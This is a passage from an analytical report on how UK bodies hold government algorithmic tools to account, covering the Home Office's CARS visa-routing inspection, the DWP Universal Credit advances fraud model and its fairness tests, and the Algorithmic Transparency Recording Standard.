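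Answering a parliamentary question for the Home Office on 28 October, Malhotra (2024), in *Visas*, stated that neither the Streaming Tool nor CARS used AI. Home Office guidance also describes CARS as using "basic algorithms" and not machine learning. This is probably right, since people write the profiles and choose the signs. But seven weeks after Malhotra's answer, the Home Office published a transparency record for CARS, one of a batch announced in the UK government's *New records detail how AI helps government make quick, accurate decisions*. The UK government's register of these records, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, describes CARS as "semi-automated".

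Whether CARS is called AI matters very little to applicants, because a rule that a person wrote can delay them as long as one that a machine learned. But a manager in the department who hears that CARS is not AI might reasonably assume that guidance on monitoring AI does not apply to it.

### Two days on site and 100 files

The chief inspector formally notified the Home Office of the inspection on 15 December 2022. Inspectors drew 100 applications at random from those the department had received worldwide on 1 November. On 10 and 11 January 2023 they visited the Croydon and Liverpool centres, where they watched officials decide cases and talked to staff up to middle-management level. They also interviewed the managers who had designed CARS, asked for every active risk profile with its equality impact assessment (EIA), and read recent minutes of the monthly meetings at which staff review the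 profiles.

Combining these methods was sensible because each could reveal things the others would miss. Files record what happened to applicants but not why a clerk typed a particular figure, and managers may not know that a centre has stopped following the policy they describe.

The inspection also had limits. The inspectors visited Croydon and Liverpool, two of the eight decision-making centres, which had 566 of the 1,230 staff that Neal lists. They did not visit any of the five overseas centres or ask applicants about their experience. All the sampled files came from one day, so the sample couldn't show whether routing was getting better or worse.

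### Why 96 per cent and 15 per cent can both be right

The inspectors judged that 96 of the 100 files had been correctly routed, which puts the true rate between about 90 and 98 per cent. Only one of the other four had started in the wrong queue. It had gone to the simple queue without meeting the criteria, and the case notes recorded the exception but gave no justification. The other three had started in the right queue, but the inspectors thought officials should then have re-routed them.

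On the day the sample came from, however, junior officials kept 3,091 of the files CARS had marked as non-complex and re-routed the other 529, or nearly 15 per cent. The two figures measure different things, so they do not contradict each other.

The 96 per cent figure measures whether files were in the queue that the rules required. CARS applies those rules to the answers on the form, before anyone has studied the supporting documents. If an applicant describes her job and travel truthfully but forgets to attach her bank statements, CARS correctly marks her file non-complex, and the junior official who finds the statements missing is also right to re-route it.

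Junior officials also have to re-route any visitor application that they would not grant, because Home Office guidance allows them to issue visas but not refuse them. Officials described the same division of work to the inspectors in January 2023. Some of the 529 files may therefore have been easy to decide, but re-routed because the junior official would have refused them. The re-routing rate for visitor visas partly reflects the number of likely refusals.

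The two percentages also have different bases. The 529 files were 15 per cent of those first marked non-complex but only 8 per cent of the 6,280 applications that day with a valid complexity code. A random sample of 100 applications would contain about eight of the 529, and the inspectors could reasonably count all eight as correctly routed.

Someone could find out what the 15 per cent means by reading the case notes. The guidance lists nine reasons for re-routing and requires the junior official to record which applied. Re-routing a case because documents are missing or refusal is likely does not suggest a fault in the tool. But CARS could perhaps have caught a previous refusal for deception, which the Home Office already has on record. At two minutes a note, sorting all 529 would take about 18 hours.

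The sample is harder to reconcile with what staff told the inspectors. Officials described "ever-increasing numbers of routing errors", and one had "no faith" in CARS as a result. They blamed the clerks who upload applications and type some details, such as income, into the tool. The daily target was 50 applications in Liverpool and 70 in Croydon, which allowed just over six minutes per application in Croydon. One member of an uploading team said they were not reading the information but "just looking for trigger words".

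Both accounts could be accurate. If one file in 100 is in the wrong queue, that is about 60 a day across the network, enough for many officials to see one regularly. Some staff may also count any file they have to re-route as an error. But a file check can miss typing mistakes unless the checker compares each file with the original form, and Neal does not say whether the inspectors did.

An instruction to staff can cause the same mistake repeatedly. A team leader in Liverpool had emailed uploaders telling them not to enter extra income that applicants received from investments, friends or family. Under the test from 2020, a man with £9,000 in wages and £6,000 from investments who planned a £1,400 trip would pass, because the trip would cost 9 per cent of his income. With the investment income left out, it would cost nearly 16 per cent and he would fail. The inspectors found no clear basis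 for the instruction, and testing the software would not have revealed it.

### Rules the department had lost track of

The inspectors were satisfied that, on balance, the Home Office was having due regard to equality, as the law requires. They found that every profile had an EIA, thought the EIAs were generally very good, and considered that the ethical problems of the Streaming Tool had been "designed out". In one week at Croydon, staff had identified 80 to 100 forgeries in applications that CARS had sent for extra checks, notably more than before the tool was introduced. Neal called this part of the Home Office "refreshingly well-run", according to *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration examines Home Office Visas, Status*, published by EIN, an information service on immigration law.

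Most of the failures came after someone had approved a rule. Ten of 45 EIAs were past their review date, nine of them by 17 to 65 weeks. The records for the profiles were worse. Thirteen were overdue for review, another 13 gave no date for the next review, and the remaining 19 were up to date.

These counts are safer to use than the percentages beside them. Neal gives 42 profiles in one place and 45 in another, probably because the inspectors counted the four low-risk nationalities separately, and some of the percentages seem to use the smaller total. Staff may also have reviewed some profiles without recording it, since the inspectors did not read the older minutes. But an SRO who asked which profiles were overdue could not have got a reliable answer either.

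Even a current EIA could be poor evidence. The inspectors read ten closely and found that five cited Wikipedia for statistics and that one of the ten linked to an article about a different nationality. Senior managers had signed these documents off. They also predicted a "minimal" impact on waiting times, which the department's own figures contradicted. One manager said "It's in the EIA" when asked how the design of CARS had taken account of the equality duty.

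The clearest example of lost control was a rule about age. In an interview, the inspectors learned that CARS was sending everyone in a certain age group straight to the simple queue. The published policy did not mention this rule. Nor did the main EIA for CARS, a thorough 44-page document that had been due for review in May 2022. Managers said a separate EIA covered the rule, and that they had left this document out of the evidence by mistake. When the separate EIA arrived, it covered only one overseas application centre. The Home Office then acknowledged that it was using the rule worldwide.

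Nobody had assessed the effect of the rule everywhere it applied. It had begun as a trial at one centre and become global policy without anyone updating the documents. The rule may still have been sensible, since it helped the people it covered and the law allows different treatment by age if there is a good enough reason. Two risk profiles treated the same age group as a sign of risk, which the department plausibly explained by saying that a group can be low-risk overall but contain a small high-risk part.

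Officials at one centre had also built their own unofficial system for choosing which applications needed extra checks, using a shared Microsoft OneNote notebook. The inspectors considered that the notebook contained "de-facto 'risk profiles'". Some entries involved protected characteristics but had no equality impact assessment (EIA). One centre also required staff to refer all first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker. The inspectors found no policy basis for this requirement and could not be satisfied that it had a legal one.

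Staff kept the notebook partly because the official way of adding risks to CARS was not working. One entry was an intelligence alert about what the inspectors considered a real threat, and they could not see why the department had not built it into CARS. Intelligence staff said they had proposed a profile backed by strong evidence, but managers rejected it as too narrow. If staff cannot get a genuine risk into the tool, they will write it down somewhere else, where nobody checks whether it is fair. Staff also said the department had considered one notebook for all centres, but Home Office lawyers were unhappy with some of the sources. If so, that centre went on using its notes even though the lawyers' objection had stopped them from spreading to other centres.

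In another departure from policy, staff were skipping some of the checks that a profile for one nationality recommended. Officials first decided whether to grant or refuse an application, and only those they wanted to grant had to undergo the check. This saved work, and a manager said that someone senior had approved it. But the check could have cleared some of the applicants whom officials had decided to refuse, and they were the people who most needed it.

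### Reviewing the reviewers

Under the Home Office's system for checking decisions, managers or colleagues were supposed to review 10 per cent of both complex and non-complex cases every day. Sixteen of the 100 sampled files had been reviewed in some way, so the overall rate looks adequate, although some of these reviews may have been requested by the officials themselves. At Croydon and Liverpool, the inspectors heard that reviews became less frequent when many new staff arrived, which is when reviews matter most.

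The inspectors had concerns about the quality of two of the 16 reviews. One was a review of an official's decision to refuse a visa to someone who wanted to spend two months with a friend. The refusal notice contained grammatical mistakes and did not cite all the rules its reasoning relied on. The reviewing manager noticed neither problem. The inspectors also said the manager had recorded extra checks that never took place. The Home Office disputed this, saying the entry meant no checks were applicable, but it accepted the faults in the notice.

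The inspectors found two weak reviews in a sample of 16, which is too small to show how common such reviews are. The true rate could be anywhere from under 4 per cent to 36 per cent. The inspectors could not find any clear higher-level process to "assure those that assure decisions", so the Home Office probably did not know the rate either.

Checks on the uploaders were even weaker. At Croydon, one technical lead did all of them, and at Liverpool it was unclear whether team leaders recorded theirs. Both centres had set up an email inbox for reporting errors, but several officials said it was quicker to correct a mistake than to report it. Skipping the report was reasonable for each official, but it harmed the department because the clerk who made the mistake never heard about it and the error was not counted in the statistics.

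### Who verified the Home Office's reply

Neal made five recommendations. The Home Office accepted all of them in its published reply on 20 April 2023, less than ten weeks after Neal sent the report to the Home Secretary, and said it had already implemented four (Home Office, 2023). The later evidence in this table comes from the 2023 guidance and Tuckett's inspection of overstayers, published in 2026.

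| Recommendation | Home Office's account in April 2023 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Settle whether CARS is temporary | Due by the end of April | Guidance published in May 2023 drops the word "interim" |
| Review all parts of CARS routinely, especially profiles and EIAs | Implemented: reviewed the profiles, changed none, "refreshed" the review dates | In 2025 a central risk team was developing the profiles |
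| Make CARS reflect all known risks and add new ones promptly | Implemented: fortnightly meetings, and a review in December 2022 | Profiles still contained no data on overstaying in 2025 |
| Stop practices that break policy, including local notes | Implemented: sent reminders to all staff | The 2023 guidance bans checks based on nationality without an approved profile |
| Improve first-line checks at every grade | Implemented: issued a new framework on 16 March | In 2025, quality checks were still missing serious errors |

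The reply describes what the department did, such as sending reminders, but not whether it worked. It also doesn't mention anyone outside the department testing the changes. The evidence for the fifth recommendation is especially weak. The inspectors had complained that staff did not fully follow the department's existing framework for checking decisions, and publishing a new framework does not show that staff follow it.

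The account of the second recommendation is puzzling. The Home Office reviewed its profiles and EIAs immediately after the inspection and found that "no changes were required". But the inspectors had just found one EIA with statistics for the wrong nationality and another that covered one centre instead of the whole world. The department had promised to amend the second EIA, so at least some of the documents needed correcting, though all the profiles may well have been justified.

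For the third recommendation, the Home Office pointed to a review of CARS in December 2022. The inspectors already knew about a workshop held that month but still recommended a review. The new fortnightly meeting is better evidence because it gives staff a regular way to propose and examine profiles.

The inspectorate can return to check whether the Home Office has acted on its recommendations. In Istanbul, inspectors examined the department's progress on family reunion recommendations that a report had made only months earlier, in September 2016. Inspectors returned to CARS in 2025, but to investigate how the Home Office prevents people from overstaying their visas rather than to test Neal's recommendations. Some of their findings are still relevant to those recommendations.

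Tuckett reports that quality checks were not preventing some serious errors in visa decisions and letters. Some managers in the visitor visa service said that the people checking refusal letters lacked training for the task. The inspectors sampled 100 people who received visas and later overstayed, so the sample cannot show how common mistakes are among all applicants. Even so, one of the five new recommendations was about managing the quality of visa decisions. The department had declared a very similar recommendation implemented more than two years earlier.

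The 2023 guidance had added a promising check, under which centres should take a random sample each month of at least 10 per cent of the people who received visas and find out whether they complied with the terms. The guidance describes records of departures from the UK as one of the best ways to do this. But those records miss some journeys, including some through Ireland, and the Home Office considers them too unreliable to use in risk profiles. A check based on them could therefore list people who had gone home on time as overstayers. No senior civil servant had overall responsibility for overstaying, so it is unclear who would have noticed the contradiction.

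### How CARS changed after the inspection

CARS now sends a much smaller share of visitor applications to the complex queue. On 1 November 2022 it marked 2,660 of 6,280 applications (42 per cent) as complex from the start. Between January 2024 and June 2025 it marked 896,185 (21.2 per cent) this way. At the earlier share, the complex queue would have received roughly 900,000 more applications over those 18 months.

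One day is too short a period for a reliable comparison, and more applicants will have had recent travel to declare after the pandemic. But the fall was at least partly deliberate. Managers had told Neal's inspectors that they intended to "be bolder with the tool", and the 2023 rules gave applicants more ways to qualify for the simple queue. The change probably spared many people like the dental nurse a long wait. However, the test that found 96 of 100 files correct was done under older rules, so it doesn't show how well the current ones work. The Home Office should repeat it on a new random sample.

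The department has also extended CARS well beyond visitors. It began sorting student applications in August 2023, according to the Home Office's student guidance, *Complexity application routing solution* (2025). It added family reunion on 2 April 2025, according to a separate document with the same title, *Complexity application routing solution* (2025), and marriage and family visas a day later, according to *Complexity application routing solution (family migration) (CARS(FM)) (accessible)* (2025). By the time of Tuckett's report, the department was considering CARS for skilled workers too.

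Neal's favourable findings do not automatically apply to these routes. The student version has two possible outcomes, while the visitor version has four, and a delay harms a refugee's child differently from a tourist. Each version needs its own sample of files and its own comparison between groups.

### What the chief inspector cannot do

The UK Borders Act 2007 gives the chief inspector a wide remit, including how the Home Office makes immigration decisions, whether it treats people consistently and whether it obeys discrimination law. Inspectors saw risk profiles that applicants and their lawyers never see. But the chief inspector can only monitor, report and recommend. Neal could not suspend the broad profile or order the centre to delete its notebook, and the Home Secretary can reject any recommendation.

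The Home Secretary also receives each report first, lays it before Parliament, and can remove passages that would harm national security or endanger someone. In the published version of Neal's report, the summary of what the risk profiles look for is blank. Some of this secrecy is justified because people could tailor their applications to a published profile. Tuckett accepted the need to guard against that but still called for greater transparency, because people will inevitably mistrust a system whose profiles are secret. While the profiles remain secret, the public depends heavily on inspectors to find a bad one.

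Delay weakens that protection, because applicants and lawyers cannot use a finding until it is published. The Home Secretary has committed to laying reports before Parliament within eight weeks if it is sitting. Neal's report took nearly ten weeks. The overstayers report went to the Home Secretary on 21 October 2025 and was published more than seven months later, in June 2026, when some of its evidence on CARS was a year old. In April 2026 six finished reports were waiting for publication, including one that the Home Office had received the previous May (EIN, 2026). EIN's *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration finds asylum decision-making declined* recorded that five were then published on a single day.

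The inspectorate has also had trouble planning its work, which matters because a tool that changes every month needs repeat inspections. The government appointed David Bolt, who led the overstayers inspection, as interim chief inspector for six months, then extended the appointment three times. In the *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration Annual Report*, Bolt wrote that these short extensions had reduced the inspectorate's output and affected its ability to publish a plan for either 2024–25 or 2025–26.

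John Tuckett took over as chief inspector in October 2025 and is changing how inspections work. ICIBI's *An inspection of asylum casework* describes a more "collaborative process" with the people being inspected, meant to produce recommendations they will commit to and carry out quickly. This could help, because officials are more likely to act on advice they think is practical. But an inspector who helped design a remedy may find it awkward to report later that it failed, so someone else should test whether it worked.

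The Home Office could arrange that test without waiting for the inspectorate. It is a client of the Government Internal Audit Agency, whose auditors could check each recommendation six months after the department says it has implemented it. For CARS, the auditors could list every profile with an overdue review, read a fresh sample of 100 files and ask staff at two centres to show them any local notes they use.

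## Auditors and parliamentary committees: the benefit models

The chief inspector's remit covers only immigration. DWP, the benefits department, uses machine learning to select claims for closer examination. The outsiders best placed to question it are the National Audit Office (NAO) and the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines how departments spend money. Both have repeatedly raised one of DWP's models since 2022. They helped make the department's fairness tests public, but most of the evidence on whether the model is fair still comes from DWP.

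### What the auditors can see and demand

The head of the NAO, the Comptroller and Auditor General, is an officer of the House of Commons, not a civil servant. The National Audit Act 1983 gives the Comptroller the right to see any document a department holds that is reasonably needed for an examination, and to demand an explanation from whoever is responsible for it. For a routing tool, these documents could include the referral log and test results that the department refuses to publish.

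The NAO audits each department's accounts every year and writes value-for-money reports on subjects the Comptroller chooses. The reports can cover whether a tool works and what it costs, but the Act does not let the Comptroller question the merits of a policy. The NAO also cannot make a department change or suspend anything.

Internal auditors can see much the same papers, but they work for the department and normally keep their findings within government. DWP can't choose what the NAO examines or stop it from publishing. The department sees each report in draft, however, so that both sides can agree the facts. This means the committee doesn't have to argue about figures, but it also gives officials a chance to negotiate the wording.

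The Public Accounts Committee usually starts from an NAO report and calls the accounting officer instead of a minister. On 4 December 2025 it questioned Sir Peter Schofield, then DWP's permanent secretary, and two colleagues about two NAO reports, with the Comptroller present. The transcript is *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2025). After a hearing, the committee publishes recommendations and the government replies in a Treasury minute. The committee can write back if the reply is inadequate.

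This process can go on for decades without fixing a problem. By 2025, successive Comptrollers had qualified DWP's accounts for 37 years running, meaning they could not give a clean opinion because of the level of fraud and error. Schofield told the MPs that after so long, a qualification "maybe starts to lose its effect".

### How the advances model works

People who claim Universal Credit can wait up to six weeks for their first payment, but they can ask for an advance and repay it out of later payments. These advances attracted fraudsters. Schofield's follow-up letter to the committee, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025), says the NAO reported in 2020 that DWP had received about 100,000 fraudulent claims in 18 months, worth an estimated £100 million to £150 million.

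DWP put its advances model into service in May 2022. It is a classifier that DWP's own staff trained on past requests. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, pieced together how it works from the department's answers to freedom of information requests:

1. The model gives a request a risk score.
2. Requests with high scores go to a caseworker.
3. A random selection of other requests goes to caseworkers too, without their knowing which these are.
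4. The caseworker either pays the advance or asks the claimant for more information.

Mixing in random requests is good design, and the Home Office's visa tool doesn't do it. It means caseworkers can't assume that everyone whose request they review is a suspect, and it gives DWP a baseline for judging the model. In a 2025 written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, DWP said the model performed about three times as well as a control group.

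Even so, most of the people the model picks out are probably honest. DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25, according to its published fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Schofield's letter gives an estimate of between nothing and £60 million for advances fraud that year, so at most about 7.5 per cent of the money went to fraudsters. If caseworkers found fraud in 7.5 per cent of random requests and in three times that share of the model's referrals, more than three-quarters of the referrals would still be false alarms. With less fraud, the share of false alarms would be higher.

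Schofield told the committee that the median decision takes a day, which limits the harm from a false alarm. But some claimants have to produce further evidence first, at a time when they may have no other income.

DWP has also developed models to detect undeclared partners, self-employed earnings, housing problems and undeclared savings, but in 2025 the advances model was the only one it used at scale. Neil Couling, the director general who leads on fraud, told the committee that DWP would probably deploy the models for partners and self-employed earnings and see whether they were worth expanding.

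### What the fairness tests found

DWP tested for bias before launch. In November 2022 the Public Accounts Committee called the results inconclusive and warned that keeping them secret could erode public trust. Currie and Spring quote the NAO's July 2023 report on the department's accounts, which described "some evidence of bias toward older claimants in some of the models". The NAO regarded this as expected, because fraudsters are more likely to say they are over 25 to get a higher payment.

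In February 2024 DWP analysed the model's results in live use. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the 11-page analysis found "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Chance is unlikely to explain a statistically significant disparity, but the disparity may still be small. With 100,000 people in each of two groups, for example, referral rates of 2.0 and 2.2 per cent would differ significantly. The finding was a good reason to ask how large the disparities were and what caused them, but it did not prove unlawful discrimination.

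DWP said in its annual report that its fairness analysis raised no "immediate concerns of discrimination, unfair treatment or detrimental impact", as quoted in Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. The department would not publish the analysis because it feared helping fraudsters. That fear is reasonable for a list of the signs the model uses, but much less so for referral rates by broad age group. In July 2025 DWP published a new assessment, which Schofield said the department had written so that it could be published. DWP could presumably have done the same a year earlier.

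The 2025 assessment showed that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, according to Civil Service World. DWP weighed its statistics against the scale of fraud, the safeguards and the delay to claimants. At the December hearing, committee member Sarah Olney cited the NAO's finding that the model referred too many non-UK nationals and too many people aged 45 and over.

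### How the 2024 analysis came out

The 2024 analysis became public through a freedom of information request by Public Law Project, a legal charity, not through the auditors or MPs. Currie and Spring date the release to August 2024 and found that DWP had refused two other people who asked for the fairness analysis or an equality impact assessment when the document already existed.

Their University of Edinburgh study covers 51 requests about DWP's automated fraud detection that people made from 2018 onwards through the public website WhatDoTheyKnow, and 44 documents that DWP released in reply.

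| Period and main subject | Requests | Answered in full | Answered in part | Refused | Information not held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022, data matching and risk analysis | 21 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 2022–2023, the advances model | 12 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 2023 onwards, newer models and fairness | 18 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 51 | 7 | 24 | 16 | 4 |

DWP released documents for four requests only after the requester complained to the Information Commissioner's Office, so people who accepted a refusal never saw them. It released one data protection assessment three times, with different amounts blacked out. The 2024 analysis was the only one of the 44 documents that audited a tool for bias, and DWP released no such analysis of its data matching.

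Seven full answers out of 51 do not prove obstruction, because the study leaves out anyone who wrote to DWP directly and some of the refusals may have been justified. But it is hard to justify giving a document to one person and refusing it to another.

Several committee members received a private briefing on the results that DWP would not publish. This was better than no disclosure, because MPs could ask difficult questions, but the privacy made it harder for them to have an outside statistician check the answers.

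### From "fairness" to "effectiveness"

Couling told the committee that he had renamed the fairness assessment an "effectiveness assessment". He said that fraudsters pretend to be disabled because disabled claimants can receive more money, so a model that catches them will appear to target disabled people. In his view, DWP should ask whether the model is better at finding fraudsters than at catching legitimate claimants by mistake.

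He has a point about unequal referral rates, but a model can be equally effective for two groups and still burden honest people in one of them far more. Suppose 100,000 people in group A and 10,000 in group B ask for advances. The model refers 2 per cent of group A and 6 per cent of group B for checks, and caseworkers reject 30 per cent of the referrals from each, so the model is equally effective for both. But among people whose requests were not rejected, the model referred 1.4 per cent of group A and 4.3 per cent of group B. Honest people in group B are three times as likely to face a check because of what others in their group did.

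DWP might be able to justify that difference, but it has to measure it first. Couling told MPs that "you cannot do a public sector equality duty kind of investigation" into these models, particularly for fraud, although he added that the department also carries out equality duty analyses. The duty applies to DWP's fraud work as well as its other work, and if a gap is hard to interpret, that is a reason to investigate it further.

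Couling, who changed the name, had led DWP's work on fraud since 2021, so the official responsible for reducing fraud was also redefining the test of whether the methods were fair. The head of analysis would have been a better person to make that decision. DWP was still using the new name in its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July, which concerns an "effectiveness assessment".

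When Olney asked about older claimants, Couling replied that pensioners can't normally get Universal Credit but can if their partner is younger, and that the model flags these couples. Olney pointed out that the problem began at 45, and Couling answered that pensioners have relationships with much younger people. This may explain some of the referrals, but it seems unlikely to explain all of those aged 45 to 54. The NAO's earlier point about people claiming to be over 25 does not explain them either. DWP could have counted how many of the people referred in that age group had a pensioner partner, but Couling gave no such figure, and the discussion moved on to retraining the model.

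He explained the nationality gap by saying that many people from abroad are not entitled to Universal Credit, and that the model detects this but also refers some people who are entitled. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, later asked DWP about this and visited the department to see restricted data. The IMA (2026) reported in August that it was satisfied that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model".

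Both accounts could be true if the model uses proxies for nationality, or if retraining changed it in between. Analysts could look for proxies by removing one input at a time, retraining a copy of the model, and checking whether the gap narrows. The IMA was right to look at the data in person, but its public account is too brief to show whether anyone ran this test.

### Whether the model pays for itself

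The committee's chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, asked how DWP knew the model was good value without an estimate of its cost. Schofield answered that it was a small experiment that had saved £4 million to £5 million over three years, compared with the £25 billion that all DWP's controls had prevented or detected in the past year. In a later letter, he put the direct saving at less than £5 million, from about 7,000 requests that caseworkers rejected after the model flagged them.

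Schofield had also told the committee that the government expects measures against fraud and error to return £3 for every £1 spent. By that standard, the model should have cost no more than about £1.7 million over the three years, including the time caseworkers spent on honest claimants. It may well have cost less, but nobody can check without a cost figure.

DWP acknowledged in the letter that it has no formal programme of random checks to measure advances fraud. It infers the level from wider statistics, so its estimate ranges from zero to £60 million. The randomly selected requests already sent to caseworkers could help narrow the range, although a quick review will miss some fraud.

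Oral evidence can also be wrong. Schofield told the MPs that Targeted Case Reviews, a much larger programme of checks on existing Universal Credit claims, had initially delivered a return of seven to one. In a written correction, Schofield said that DWP had initially expected that return. Without help from auditors, a committee could easily mistake a forecast for a result.

The chair thought Couling's answer on fairness had "some edges there that we might want to examine further", but time was short and he suggested continuing by letter. The committee's report the following February called for more "stretching" plans and more attention to mistakes by staff, according to Civil Service World's *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown*. In May, after the government had replied, the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Chair to the Permanent Secretary* (2026) pressed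 DWP on its target for overpayments, official error and data-sharing with the Department for Education, but not on the fairness of the model.

The Cabinet Office's *New Permanent Secretary of the Department for Work and Pensions Appointed* (2026) announced in June that Dame Sarah Healey would replace Schofield. As the new accounting officer, she takes on the duty to answer to the committee, but she did not give the December evidence, so MPs who want to hold DWP to it will need to quote the transcript.

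### The live test of November 2026

In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked DWP how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many referrals had been upheld and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that DWP does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That fits the department's account of the advances model, which refers people to caseworkers rather than fraud investigators. The minister gave none of the figures Spencer had asked for, even for referrals to caseworkers.

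The following month the permanent secretary told the Public Accounts Committee about a limited live test of a model that helps choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), staff will make all the decisions, but researchers warned that some claimants could be disadvantaged. Using a model was a change from 2023, when DWP told a requester that the reviews used automation but no model or machine learning.

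It is also a much bigger use of AI than checking advances. About 6,000 people, including contractors' staff, work on the reviews, and they examined 900,000 cases in the year before the December 2025 hearing. Couling said about 28 per cent of reviews found an incorrect claim. At that rate, 900,000 reviews would find 252,000 incorrect claims, and about 650,000 other people would go through a check that found no error.

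The best argument for the model is that it could spare people with correct claims a review. If better selection raised the share of reviews that find an incorrect claim to 40 per cent, DWP could find the same 252,000 incorrect claims with 630,000 reviews, and 270,000 people with correct claims would avoid one. But the remaining reviews might fall more heavily on particular groups or repeatedly on the same people. The committee had already received confidential evidence from someone who had been reviewed three times.

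A limited test is the right way to find out, provided DWP designs it to answer the question. The department should assign claims at random to the old or the new method of selection, then compare success rates and the burden on honest claimants in each group. It should also decide beforehand how large a gap between groups would stop the expansion. The NAO would be more useful examining this design now than waiting for the results.

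### What two other committees found in 2026

The missing cost figure for the advances model is part of a wider problem. In *Rewiring the state* (June 2026), the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that poor data on digital spending, which exceeds £26 billion a year across the public sector, prevents the government from "holding those responsible to account". The committee also thought that inflated savings forecasts encouraged a belief that government would reward over-optimism more than honesty. Such a belief would discourage an SRO from reporting that a routing tool isn't working.

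According to the Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), the government replied that its financial systems did not allow it to publish annual figures for this spending, but that it would consider improvements "over time". It agreed to write a strategy to reduce dependence on particular suppliers, but did not engage with the proposal for a Government Chief Digital Officer at permanent secretary level. Auditors can demand any record a department has, but this power is little help when the department has not recorded its costs.

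The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, went further in September in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It found that people often don't know when AI affects them, that the law is patchy and that no single body coordinates regulation, so some people harmed by AI will have no redress. It called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator, with strong sanctions for organisations that damage human rights. The government had two months to respond.

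A regulator with such powers could force a department to fix a tool, which neither the NAO nor the Public Accounts Committee can do. But it would have to cover companies as well as government, on issues from sexual deepfakes to facial recognition, so it might take a long time to get to a benefit model that delays most people by only a day.

### Where an audit stops

The advances model saved less than £5 million in three years, which is small next to the £309.5 billion DWP spent on welfare payments in 2025–26 alone, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation*. But the model scores almost a million requests a year, according to *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a report by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Auditors who choose subjects by spending and financial risk will tend to miss tools like this. The NAO came across the model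 because benefit fraud costs billions, but a tool that sorts visas or letters has no such link to a large loss in the accounts.

An audit of DWP may not cover the models that select benefit claims. For its October 2026 report on innovation, the NAO examined six examples from across the department, including jobcentre trials, child maintenance payments and staff training materials. Its conclusion that DWP has many of the "necessary building blocks" for innovation is encouraging, but it is not evidence that the models selecting claims are fair.

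Audits also go out of date quickly. DWP's 2025 assessment covered the year to March 2025, and by the December hearing the department was already retraining the model. Any later change in referral rates would not be covered until the next assessment.

The more serious weakness is that auditors may review a department's analysis without repeating it. The NAO's findings on non-UK nationals match DWP's own assessment, so the auditors probably relied on the department's calculations. Such a review can confirm that the method is sensible and the conclusions follow from the figures, but it can easily miss a bad choice in how analysts prepared the data. Suppose caseworkers rejected 300 of 1,000 referred claims from one group, but 120 of those people had simply failed to send documents in time. DWP could report a success rate of 30 per cent when caseworkers had confirmed a problem in only 18 per cent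 of the claims, and auditors would not notice unless they opened the records.

The NAO already has the right to inspect the benefit models. It could take one month of requests, recalculate the referral rates for each group and have caseworkers from outside the fraud command re-judge a few hundred referrals blind. The Public Accounts Committee could ask for this before it next questions DWP, so that the accounting officer has to answer for figures the department did not produce.

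## Public records, regulators and courts

Auditors and MPs choose their own subjects, and most routing tools are too cheap to attract their attention. Applicants, journalists and campaigners can instead read what the department publishes about its tool, request documents under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, complain to a regulator or go to court.

### Which tools need a public record

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), the template for these public records, dates from November 2021 and became compulsory for central government in February 2024. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) applies to every department, and to agencies and other public bodies that deal with the public. Councils and police forces can choose whether to take part.

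A tool in pilot or full use needs a record if it deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect people. Triage can count as influence. One of the policy's examples is a tool that scores the complexity of a case and uses the score to assign a caseworker. CARS, the Home Office's visa tool, broadly fits that description. But such a tool needs a record only if an assessment finds that the scoring could affect decisions. Departments also identify their own tools, so a department that believes its tool "only routes" could decide not to publish a record. The Home Office did publish one for CARS, but only in December 2024, three years after it introduced the tool.

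Officials decide what to leave out by imagining that somebody has requested the complete record under the Freedom of Information Act. They publish what they would have released and describe the rest in general terms or remove it. Valid reasons for withholding information include national security and the risk that people will game the tool. Commercial confidentiality is also valid, but under the policy departments should not apply it too broadly. If officials could not even confirm that the tool exists, they publish nothing, which should be unusual under the policy.

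Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 published records in May 2025, of which 53 had appeared in the previous year. Departments have since added others, including one for the Foreign Office's letter sorter. When an MP asked whether the government kept a register of its AI systems, Murray, answering for the science department, pointed to the ATRS (*Government Departments*, 2026). Eleven days later Murray told another questioner that there was "no single mandated reporting mechanism" that counts every tool in use. Without that count, nobody can say whether the 59 records covered most of the tools that need one or only a small fraction.

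The ATRS is a policy, not a law. Murray said the government enforces it through digital spending controls, which require a team to commit to publishing a record before it receives funds. The UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) describes a looser rule. Teams have to explain how they will comply only if their request is rated as high-risk or needs the closest control, and answering "no" does not lead to automatic rejection. Spending controls also don't apply to a tool that needs no new money.

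### What a record contains and who checks it

The government's guidance for people who write these records, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), was written for an earlier version of the template, but the main subjects are the same:

- **Owner:** the job title of the senior responsible owner (SRO), who should ideally answer for how staff use the tool and not just for building it.
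- **Human review:** how the tool fits into the decision, when staff can override it, what training they receive and how people can appeal.
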